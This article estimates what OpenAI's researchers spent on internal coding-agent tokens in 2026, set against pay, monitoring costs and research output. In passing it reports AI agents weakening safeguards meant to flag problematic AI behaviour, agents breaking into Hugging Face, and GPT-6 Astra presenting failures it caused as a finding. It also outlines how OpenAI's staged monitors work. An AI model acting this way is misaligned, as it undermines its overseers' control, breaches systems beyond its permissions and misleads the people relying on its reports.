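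All of these estimates assume that OpenAI earns the same margin on researchers' tokens, valued at API prices, as on its whole business. But much of its revenue comes from subscriptions, where the price per token depends on how much a customer uses. A subscriber who rarely opens ChatGPT pays a lot per token. The Next Web notes that agents running all day can use far more computing power than a subscription pays for. Since OpenAI has both kinds of subscriber, it's hard to tell whether its margin on API tokens is higher or lower than its average.

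Margins also change whenever prices do. In the example of 16 agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, a day's usage had a list price of $7,027 before the 21 August price cut and $5,437 after it, although the chips did the same work. If the running cost stayed at $2,100 a day, it rose from 30% of the list price to 39%. Astra adds more uncertainty because its list price is higher than Sol's and OpenAI hasn't revealed what it costs to run.

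### What does the whole research organisation use?

The two published percentiles imply that mean usage in August was at least $940 a day. The same calculation for October gives a minimum of $3,260 a day (0.1 × $23,000 + 0.4 × $2,400).

The true mean could be much higher, because these minimums count even the heaviest users at only $7,000 or $23,000. One way to estimate the missing usage is to assume that it follows a lognormal distribution. Incomes often have roughly this shape, with a few very large values that pull the mean far above the median. The mean then depends on the median and on σ, a measure of how spread out the values are:

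**σ = ln(90th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.2816**

**Mean = median × e^(σ²/2)**

For August, σ is 1.92 and the mean is about $3,770 a day, four times the minimum. For October, σ is 1.76 and the mean is about $11,400. On this assumption, the top tenth of researchers accounted for nearly three-quarters of all usage in August.

Those higher means are hard to reconcile with how long the agents ran. For August, a mean of $3,770 would require about $152 of tokens per agent-hour, four times the $38 that the minimum implies. Peter Steinberger's agents used about $18 an hour, even with Fast mode. The true mean is probably much closer to the minimum than to the lognormal estimate, unless the running-time figures leave out a lot of work that the dollar figures include.

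OpenAI hasn't published a headcount, so the yearly totals below assume 1,000 people. They would halve for 500 people or double for 2,000. Each range for API value runs from 250 working days to all 365 days. For running costs, the low end uses the lower API value with a 70% margin, and the high end uses the higher API value with a 33% margin.

| Estimate of the mean | Per person per day | Yearly value at API prices | Yearly running cost |
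|---|---|---|---|
| August, minimum | $940 | $235 million to $343 million | $71 million to $230 million |
| August, lognormal | $3,770 | $0.94 billion to $1.38 billion | $0.28 billion to $0.92 billion |
| October, minimum | $3,260 | $0.82 billion to $1.19 billion | $0.24 billion to $0.80 billion |
| October, lognormal | $11,400 | $2.85 billion to $4.16 billion | $0.86 billion to $2.79 billion |

These totals are what a full year would cost if usage stayed at the August or October level. Actual usage in 2026 was much lower because it started from almost nothing. If usage doubled every month, as Emberson found it recently had, usage in all the months before October would add up to about as much as in October alone. At the minimum mean, 1,000 researchers would have used roughly $140 million to $200 million of tokens by the end of October, at API prices.

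### How large is that in OpenAI's budget?

Even at October's level, researchers' agents probably use a small part of OpenAI's research computing budget. This comparison is rough because press accounts of OpenAI's finances are clearer about its total costs than about its spending on research computing.

Zitron, citing The Information, puts OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at $5.7 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $1.22 per dollar of revenue. Total adjusted costs were therefore about $12.7 billion for the quarter, or about $51 billion a year. Subtracting the projected $14.1 billion for inference leaves about $36 billion a year for research computing, salaries, marketing and everything else.

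If half of that goes to research computing, the budget is about $18 billion a year. October's minimum running cost would be between 1% and 4% of it, and the lognormal estimate would be between 5% and 15%. Most of the budget would still go to experiment compute, which covers training and test runs. But the share for agents could grow quickly. Three more doublings of usage at the same prices and margins would raise October's minimum to between $2 billion and $6.4 billion a year.

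OpenAI's net loss for 2025 is a poor basis for this comparison. Clark reports that accounting charges from the company's restructuring inflated it to $38.5 billion.

OpenAI could replace these estimates with a direct measurement. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log the processor time, model and tokens used for each internal request, and publish a summary of how they divide their computing power, perhaps every two weeks. The summary would group researchers' agents with other research work, but the logs would show the agents' usage separately.

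### The cost of monitoring the agents

OpenAI also runs AI systems that watch its agents for dangerous behaviour, which also need chips. OpenAI estimated this overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August. Constantin (2026) reported the estimate the next day in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The percentage applies only to monitored inference, so OpenAI's total computing costs rise by much less than a fifth.

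The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. If they detect something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any visible reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards.

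OpenAI requires this system for reinforcement learning and evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. After 7 August, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools, including researchers' coding agents that run on Astra. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents before the new system, but it doesn't say whether agents on Sol now get the same multistage checks.

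If the 20% applies to a researcher's whole day, it raises OpenAI's cost of running $7,000 of tokens by $420 to $940, to a total of roughly $2,500 to $5,600. For 1,000 researchers at October's minimum mean, it adds about $50 million to $160 million a year. OpenAI doesn't say whether its usage figures include the monitors' tokens, but they probably don't, because they rank people by their own use of agents.

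The overhead for coding agents could differ from 20%, since OpenAI says it "varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads". Coding agents use much of their computing power to reread old text, while the first detectors check only newly written tokens, so monitoring should add relatively little overhead. But an investigator that examines a session lasting many hours has much more to read.

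The 20% also leaves out people's time. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. A false alarm can therefore interrupt several people and stop a researcher's work, even if the monitoring used only a few dollars of computing power.

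## How does the cost compare with a researcher's pay?

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used tokens at a rate of about $600,000 a year at API prices. That is more than the base salary OpenAI advertises for most research jobs, but less than a third of what an employee costs the company, including stock. A researcher at the 90th percentile used tokens at a yearly rate of about three times that full cost.

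### From daily to yearly figures

Pay is usually quoted by the year, so the daily token figures need converting. A year has about 250 working days.

| Usage | Per day | Over 250 working days | Over 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, August | $600 | $150,000 | $219,000 |
| 90th percentile, August | $7,000 | $1.75 million | $2.56 million |
| Median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 | $876,000 |
| 90th percentile, October | $23,000 | $5.75 million | $8.40 million |

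If OpenAI averaged usage over all seven days, the last column is correct. If it averaged over working days only, the true total is between the two columns, because some agents keep running at weekends.

Commentators' totals differ partly for this reason. Tunguz puts the 90th percentile in August at a rate of $2.5 million a year, which is $7,000 a day for 365 days, rounded down. Counting only working days would have cut that by almost a third. According to EETOP's headline, someone at OpenAI uses more than a million yuan of tokens a month. At the article's rate of 47,000 yuan for $7,000, the total passes a million whether the month is counted as 22 working days (about 1.03 million yuan) or 30 days (1.41 million).

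The annual total depends more on which month's figure is used than on whether weekends are counted. The same calculation with October's figure gives more than three times Tunguz's total. Emberson found that usage was doubling about every month, so any annualised figure is soon out of date.

The annualised figure of $876,000 also overstates actual usage in 2026. Someone who stayed at the median from February to mid-October would have used roughly $100,000 of tokens, counting weekends. If their usage had then held at $2,400 a day until the end of December, their total for the year would be about $290,000, a third of the annualised figure.

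### What OpenAI pays its researchers

In 2025, OpenAI advertised many research jobs at base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $440,000, plus stock. The midpoint is $370,000, or $1,480 per working day.

At OpenAI, stock is worth far more than salary. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock compensation there averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Adding that to the salary gives about $1.87 million a year.

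An employer also covers payroll taxes, health insurance, retirement contributions and office space. OpenAI doesn't publish these costs, but $100,000 a year is a reasonable guess for someone paid this much. That would bring the total cost of employing them to $1.97 million a year, or $7,880 per working day.

The stock figure is the weakest part of this estimate. It's an average for all employees, so a few very large awards could raise it far above what most people get. But researchers probably receive more stock than OpenAI's office staff, because AI companies compete hardest for them. The figure is also from 2025, before the rise in token use, and pay may have changed since.

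OpenAI also doesn't need cash to pay researchers in stock, but it does need cash for chips and electricity. Existing shareholders bear the cost of the stock by owning a smaller part of the company. A finance department worried about running out of cash might therefore compare tokens with salaries alone, while a shareholder would want to include the stock.

### Tokens compared with pay

Here is the value of a researcher's tokens at API prices, over 250 working days, as a multiple of each measure of pay:

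| Usage | Base salary ($370,000) | Salary and stock ($1.87 million) | Full employment cost ($1.97 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, August | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 90th percentile, August | 4.7 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Median, October | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 90th percentile, October | 15.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

The median researcher's tokens were worth less than half of a base salary in August and more than one and a half times a base salary by October. Even in October, they came to only 30% of the full cost of employing a researcher.

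The August figure for the 90th percentile is close to total pay, and which is larger depends on the number of days counted. Over 250 days the tokens were worth 11% less than the full employment cost, and over 365 days they were worth 30% more. By October the figure was $23,000 per working day, a rate of $5.75 million a year. Some senior researchers may cost OpenAI that much, but the average employee doesn't.

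These multiples fall if we use OpenAI's own cost of running the models, which is probably between 30% and 67% of the API price. At the 90th percentile in October, that would be $1.7 million to $3.9 million a year, or 0.9 to 2 times the full cost of employing a researcher. For the median researcher, it would be $180,000 to $400,000 a year, or 9% to 20% of the full employment cost.

The table pairs each level of token use with the same pay, but OpenAI ranked people by usage, not salary. A junior engineer who runs many agents could be at the 90th percentile, and a highly paid scientist who works mostly on theory could be well below the median. The multiple for any one person could therefore be much higher or lower than the table shows.

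### The ratio for the whole research organisation

OpenAI's November report included a section on internal agent usage relative to human labour costs. This ratio is more useful to a budget planner than a comparison for one person, but it depends heavily on what each figure includes.

For a whole organisation, the right token figure is the mean, because multiplying it by the number of people gives the total. The published percentiles imply a mean of at least $3,260 a day in October. The ratio of tokens to labour costs could then be any of these:

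| October tokens counted at | Labour cost including stock ($7,880 a day) | Labour cost without stock ($1,880 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| API prices | 41% | 173% |
| Running cost | 12% to 28% | 52% to 116% |

Someone could use the same usage data to report that agents cost OpenAI either an eighth as much as its researchers or nearly twice as much. Both ratios use the lowest possible mean, so the true ratios are higher if the mean is higher.

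The rise in the ratio of token spending to labour costs is easier to establish than its level. With labour costs held constant, the minimum ratio rose about three and a half times between August and October under every definition. Pay would have had to more than triple in those two months to keep the ratio from rising. In August, the minimum was 12% at API prices with stock included in pay.

The ratio can rise without OpenAI replacing people with agents. It would rise if the company kept every researcher and gave each of them more agents, or if researchers switched to a model with a higher list price. To detect replacement, we would need to know whether OpenAI is hiring fewer people than it would have without the agents.

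### What does an agent-workday cost?

The mean cost in August was at least $940. Divided by 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, that is at least $303 per agent-workday. In October, the mean was at least $3,260, with 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday, or at least $572 per agent-workday.

A human workday costs $1,480 in salary or $7,880 in full, so for the same eight hours an agent in October was between 2.6 and 14 times cheaper than a person. Whether that saves OpenAI money depends on how much the agent gets done in that time. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures only running time, so OpenAI pays the $303 for each one whether or not the agent solves the problem. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes them as days of research output, but if that were right, OpenAI could buy a day of research for about $300 and would have little reason to hire anyone.

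It is fairer to compare the cost of a finished task. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 35% of delegated tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, an agent works on it for eight hours at $572, and the researcher spends an hour checking each attempt. At a 35% success rate, OpenAI needs about 2.9 attempts for each success.

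| Cost of one finished task | Counting salary only | Counting full employment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher does it in six hours | $1,110 | $5,910 |
| Agent: tokens | $1,634 | $1,634 |
| Agent: checking by the researcher | $529 | $2,814 |
| Agent: total | $2,163 | $4,448 |

The agent costs less than a researcher's pay including stock, but about twice as much as the salary alone. If we use OpenAI's running cost instead of API prices, the tokens would cost between $490 and $1,095, which could make the agent slightly cheaper than even the salary.

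Including all employment costs, an hour of the researcher's time costs $985, more than the agent's entire eight-hour run. OpenAI can therefore afford to waste a lot of tokens if doing so saves its researchers time. Running three agents on the same task and using an automated test to pick out the correct answer could cost less than having a person read through one doubtful attempt.

The example favors agents in some ways. If one agent fails at a task, the next may well fail too, so the real number of attempts could be higher. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they presumably keep the ones they expect agents to fail. An agent might cost $4,448 to finish a delegated task but be unable, at any price, to finish the tasks researchers keep.

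Other assumptions in this comparison count against the agent. An agent may need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person six hours, which would cut the token cost to about $68 per success. Failed attempts can contain useful work, and a researcher who notices an obvious failure won't spend an hour on it. The agent can also work overnight and have the result ready in the morning. If other people are waiting for it, the time saved may be worth more than the tokens cost.

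### When does the spending pay for itself?

An employer doesn't need agents to be cheaper than people. It needs the extra work that a researcher gets done with agents to be worth more than the tokens. We can write this as:

**Spending pays if g × V > C**

Here V is the value of what the researcher would produce in a day without agents, g is the increase in output as a share of V, and C is the daily cost of the tokens. If V is $10,000 and g is 20%, the company gains $2,000 a day and should be willing to spend up to that amount on tokens.

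Nobody knows V for an AI researcher, but pay is a starting point. If V equals the full employment cost of $7,880 a day, agents must increase output by at least these amounts:

| Usage | Gain needed at API prices | Gain needed at running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median, August | 8% | 2% to 5% |
| 90th percentile, August | 89% | 27% to 60% |
| Median, October | 30% | 9% to 20% |
| 90th percentile, October | 292% | 88% to 196% |

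The median researcher's August usage is easy to justify, since the cost would be covered by an 8% gain in output, equivalent to less than 40 minutes of work in an eight-hour day. Usage at the 90th percentile in October is much harder to justify. At API prices, a researcher at that level would have to produce nearly four times as much as they would without agents to cover the cost.

The time spent supervising agents has to be subtracted from the gain. A researcher who supervises agents for three hours of an eight-hour day loses 37.5% of their normal output. If the agents contribute 60% of that normal output, the net gain is 22.5%, worth $1,773 a day. That would cover the August median of $600 but not the October median of $2,400 at API prices.

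Tunguz roughly estimates that agents double a researcher's output. He treats the agents' time as two extra overnight shifts and assumes that half of that work is usable, because OpenAI reported that people had to step in on more than half of the longer tasks. That adds the equivalent of one full shift, which would be worth $7,880 a day, enough to cover even $7,000 of tokens.

This assumes that when an agent's work succeeds, an hour of it produces as much as an hour of a person's. It also relies on a misreading of the intervention rate, which OpenAI gave only for successful tasks. Those tasks got done, so they shouldn't count as waste, and the figure leaves out the tasks that failed. The real yield could be higher or lower than half.

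The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 OpenAI staff in which the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This implies that six people with agents would be as useful as ten without them. Each of the six would do the work of 1.67 people, a productivity gain (g) of 67%, worth about $5,250 a day at full employment cost. That is more than twice the October median, but less than a quarter of the $23,000 at the 90th percentile.

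We shouldn't put much weight on the answer, because the choice was hypothetical and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. Respondents may have imagined losing the least productive 40% of the team, which would mean the agents are worth less than this calculation suggests. They may also have imagined three months of disruption to work that already depends on agents, which would make access look more valuable than it was when they started using them.

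### Why pay is only a floor

A sensible company won't pay someone $1.97 million a year for work it expects to be worth less. Pay is therefore a minimum for V, and the gains in the table are the most that agents would need to deliver. If a researcher's work is worth twice their pay, the required gains halve.

For AI researchers, V could be many times their pay, because they decide how to use very expensive computers. If OpenAI spends $18 billion a year on research computing and has 1,000 people in its research organisation, both rough assumptions, that is $18 million a year per person, or $72,000 per working day. If agents saved 10% of each researcher's computing by helping to catch mistakes before they ruin a training run, that would be worth $7,200 a day, slightly more than the August figure for the 90th percentile.

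That only works if agents make better use of the computing power OpenAI already has. If they just run more experiments, OpenAI has to provide the processors for them, and the cost of those processors belongs in C along with the cost of the tokens.

Pay is also an imperfect minimum estimate of what a researcher's work is worth. OpenAI may pay some researchers more than their work is worth to keep them from joining a competitor. It also can't know in advance which projects will succeed, so pay reflects the expected value of the work, and much of that work will turn out to be worth very little. Producing twice as much doesn't always create twice the value, because a researcher who can now test twenty ideas instead of ten was probably already testing the best ten.

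### When will tokens cost more than developers?

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, has projected that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. By one measure, this has already happened at OpenAI, where the median researcher's daily token spending passed $532 in August. That is the median US software developer's pay per working day, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of about $133,000 a year for May 2024.

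OpenAI's researchers earn much more than the average developer, and most other employers, unlike OpenAI, pay close to API prices for tokens. For an ordinary software company, spending $532 a day on tokens for each developer would double the cost of employing them, and their work would have to be worth that much more to customers.

Prices are also falling. ITPro cites an index of token spending in which the average price fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents on 5 September. A developer could use 266 million tokens a day at $2 per million before the cost passed $532, and 537 million at 99 cents. The larger amount is about a seventeenth of what 16 agents would use in the earlier example of a $7,000 day, so a single agent running around the clock at that pace would be enough to reach it.

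Gartner's projection therefore depends less on token prices than on whether ordinary companies can find enough useful work to keep agents running all day. A developer who uses an agent for an hour or two a day won't come close to spending as much as a salary on tokens, even at June's prices, but one who leaves several running overnight could spend that much well before 2028.

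## What has OpenAI got for the money?

OpenAI's researchers each produce about seven times as much code as they did before 2026, and in October their agents finished nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they were given without help. The evidence that agents save researchers time is fairly strong, but it is much harder to tell whether OpenAI's models are improving faster as a result.

### Code, experiments and requests for help

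By OpenAI's count, code output per researcher in July was about seven times the average before 2026. In October it was 7.45 times.

Code output grew by only about 6% between July and October, while the value of the median researcher's tokens rose nearly 15-fold, from $162 to about $2,400 a day. Most of the increase in code output came when typical usage was still cheap.

Some of the later usage may have produced no extra code. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI says the dollar value of usage can rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or because the models and the software around them behave differently. Researchers also use agents for work that involves little new code, such as watching training runs. And someone has to review what agents write, which may limit how much of it a team can use.

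The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of the code's value. If an agent copies a 200-line function into five files, it adds 1,000 lines, while a programmer who reuses the original adds about five. Harmful changes also count the same as useful fixes. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI incident report of 20 October in which two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

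Researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Agents probably helped, but OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over that period, and with more chips a team can run more experiments of the same size even without agents.

A count of experiments can also include reruns of experiments that failed because of a bug, and runs that have little to do with improving a model. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the processors allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing new safety and security measures.

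The fall in requests for human help is more convincing. The number of new threads posted each day in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels has dropped by more than half since January, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the traffic. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers are probably asking colleagues less because they are getting answers elsewhere, and OpenAI's staff say agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

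The support teams may have saved less than half their time, though. If agents now handle the easy questions, the ones that still reach people probably take longer to answer. Better documentation or more reliable infrastructure could also explain part of the drop.

By OpenAI's count, the workweeks its staff contributed to safety and alignment rose 77% from January through September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI linked this to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers' use of agents may therefore have had little to do with the increase.

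### How often do agents finish a task?

To measure success, OpenAI uses an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines the tasks researchers gave to agents. It estimates how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. These are the latest results, as EconoTimes reports them:

| Type of task | Period (2026) | Finished without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
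| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

The gap between the last two rows probably reflects how different the jobs are. An agent that monitors a training run reads logs and reports anything unusual. Inference and serving code runs finished models for users, so it has to be fast, correct and compatible with a lot of other software.

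The 79% may be less impressive than it looks. If nothing is wrong in four out of five checks, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 80% of the time and misses every fault. To judge a monitoring agent, we need to know how many real faults it caught and how many false alarms it raised.

The 25% success rate on complex inference coding tasks may understate agents' performance. Udinmwen's article counts the other 75% as failures, but these include any tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in. Over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed such help in the six months before the September report. If that was still true in October, the 35% of these tasks that agents finished alone were less than half of all successes, so the total success rate was above 70%.

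The assisted successes are more useful the less help they needed. An intervention could be a ten-second correction or an hour of debugging, and both count the same in the success rate.

The classifier also can't label every task a success or failure, and OpenAI left the uncertain ones out of the September report. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 40 as successes, 30 as failures and 30 as uncertain. The reported success rate would be 57% (40 out of 70), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The reported rate is too high if uncertain tasks fail more often than the rest, which seems likely for work that ends without a clear result.

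### Did the agents improve, or did the tasks change?

Success rates can rise even if agents don't improve, because researchers choose which tasks to give them. OpenAI cautioned that the tasks its researchers delegated may have changed between March and October.

Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work, and agents always finish 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. The overall success rate then depends entirely on the mix:

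| Share of monitoring tasks | Share of serving-code tasks | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25% |
| 20% | 80% | 36% |
| 39% | 61% | 46% |
| 60% | 40% | 57% |

Moving 39% of the work from serving code to monitoring raises the rate from 25% to 46%, which is close to the rise OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. Researchers did give agents much more run monitoring between January and August, so the real mix shifted in this direction.

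Researchers also gave agents longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, since adding more eight-hour tasks can't lower the rate for three-hour ones. But two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

At least some of the improvement is probably real, because OpenAI's models got much stronger between March and October and the rates rose in both length bands. Researchers also had months to learn how to write clearer instructions and which tasks to keep for themselves. OpenAI benefits from that learning, even though it isn't an improvement in the agents. To separate the agents' improvement from the researchers', OpenAI could give each new model the same set of old tasks.

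### How long a task can researchers leave to an agent?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's success rates to argue that agents are far less capable at real work than popular forecasts suggest. Many of those forecasts rely on a chart by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The chart tracks the length of tasks that models can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

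Extending that chart with newer benchmark results gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, so that estimate is about 12 minutes.

A rough check gives a similar answer. In October, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of tasks twice as long. If the odds of success rise by the same factor each time task length halves, agents would finish 80% of tasks about 17 minutes long.

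The comparison puts OpenAI's agents at a disadvantage, however. Some delegated tasks may be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. A researcher might ask an agent to find the bug behind a disappointing result when there is no bug and the idea doesn't work. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, no agent can succeed at more than 80%, however short the tasks are. Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because their tasks have known solutions. OpenAI also counts a task as unsuccessful if someone had to help, even briefly.

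Researchers don't always need 80% reliability. An agent that succeeds a third of the time is useful if checking its work takes a few minutes, but much less useful if the only way to check an analysis is to repeat it.

### What would researchers give up to keep their agents?

In OpenAI's survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for frontier agents. The median answer for computing power was 30%, EconoTimes reports.

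Someone who would give up 30% of their computing power for agents thinks the team could do at least as well with agents and 70% of its chips as with all of its chips and no agents. They therefore value agents at least as much as a 43% increase in the computing power they would have left (30 ÷ 70).

Researchers' willingness to give up two colleagues in five is good evidence that they value agents highly. The survey also covers benefits that are hard to count, such as getting a quick answer to a question or trying an idea that would otherwise take too long.

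But the trade was hypothetical, and the answers depend on what people imagined having instead. Those who pictured going back to older agents were valuing only the latest improvements, while those who pictured writing all their code by hand were valuing agents as a whole. The median also doesn't show how much people disagreed. Half of the respondents might have been willing to give up 10% of their staff or less, or nearly everyone might have answered 40%.

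In interviews, the researchers were more critical. They complained about poor code, faulty analysis, "AI slop" (low-quality AI output) and the agents' research judgment. This is compatible with the survey, because a researcher can be tired of correcting an agent's mistakes and still get more done with it than without it.

The interviews also covered where the ideas behind new models came from, which matters more than the amount of code. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

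If Codex contributed to those insights, they could be worth more than everything else in this section. A change that saved 5% of an $18 billion research computing budget would be worth $900 million a year. But it's hard to judge an agent's contribution from interviews. The agent may have proposed the idea or run the analysis in which a person noticed something, and people may remember the same event differently.

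### What have controlled trials found?

People can be badly wrong about how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and collected 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, it randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

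That result is out of date, because the developers used tools from early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August. In February 2026 it reported that developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought they probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks they expected it to help with most.

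Neither trial shows how much OpenAI's researchers gain from much stronger agents in late 2026. The first does show that we shouldn't convert the survey answers directly into productivity. Someone who runs eight agents at once is also difficult to time, since an hour of their attention may be spread over eight tasks.

OpenAI could give randomly chosen teams a lower daily token limit for a month, which its researchers would be more likely to accept than losing their agents. People who don't know which teams had the limit could then judge the results. A month of research is hard to judge, but the comparison would be more informative than asking researchers to imagine losing their agents.

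### How do the models do on someone else's work?

Epoch AI has tested leading models on its own regular work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Its staff graded the output against the requirements they would set for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average.

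They still count 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for changes if a person had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes resembles the faulty analysis that OpenAI's researchers complained about. Epoch had it run a small experiment on other AI models, and it gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, though its own setup had caused them. The experiment would still have counted as completed in a measure of research activity, even though its conclusion would have misled anyone who trusted it.

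Agents sometimes meet the standard. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

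The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. The same bias may inflate OpenAI's success rates, which come from an AI classifier. Checking a sample of the classifier's judgments against those of experienced researchers would show how serious the problem is.

Epoch's results don't contradict OpenAI's. Epoch's 65% is the share of requirements met, while OpenAI's 46% is the share of tasks finished. If Epoch had counted only finished tasks, every model would have scored zero. Their work also differs, since Epoch studies AI and doesn't build frontier models. OpenAI's researchers can choose which tasks to delegate and correct an agent halfway through, so a model that couldn't replace an Epoch employee can still be very useful to them.

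### Does a capability index measure progress better?

For OpenAI, research progress means finding out how to build better and safer models. A researcher can write more code, run more experiments and have agents finish every task while pursuing an idea that doesn't work. Another who notices early that the idea is bad might make more progress without producing any code.

Even real gains in one part of the job have a limited effect on the whole. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and agents make it seven times faster. The same work then takes about 66% of the original time, so the researcher is only about 1.5 times as fast overall. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to account for a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power for experiments is also a limit.

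The November report includes a section on "OpenAI ECI", a measure that OpenAI lists as an output of research alongside code and experiments. The name refers to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score. The combined score can compare models over a longer period than any one benchmark, because a single benchmark can't distinguish models when it is new and they do too badly, or when it is old and they get nearly everything right.

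An index like this comes closer to measuring progress because it rates the models the research produced. If agents are speeding up research a great deal, scores should eventually rise faster, but they can also rise faster for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the top score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, a year before OpenAI released Codex. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

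METR has tried to separate these causes at Anthropic, which has its own version of the index. METR staff spent eleven weeks there reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

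METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

These results are for Anthropic, so they don't show what OpenAI has gained, but they do suggest how to interpret its index. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to double the pace of progress, AI must speed up researchers' work by much more than two times, perhaps by about ten, because progress also depends on things other than their labour. If that's right, agents could be saving OpenAI's researchers a lot of time even if its index shows only a modest acceleration.

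The scale of an index also depends on the statistical model behind it. Five points at the bottom may not represent the same improvement as five points at the top, so a claim that progress has doubled partly reflects how the scale was built. Benchmarks also do not fully reflect useful work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

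Any benefits will also be delayed, because a model that OpenAI tests in October depends on ideas and training runs from months earlier, when its researchers used far fewer tokens. Any benefits from the days in October when spending reached $23,000 will mostly appear in models OpenAI releases in 2027.

OpenAI could get a more direct measure by training small models with last year's methods and with this year's, then comparing how much computing power the two sets of models need to reach the same score. That would separate the effect of better ideas from the effect of bigger computers. To find out how much of the improvement came from agents, OpenAI would also have to record who or what contributed each idea during the work, instead of asking researchers to remember it later.

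## Is another dollar better spent on agents, people or experiments?

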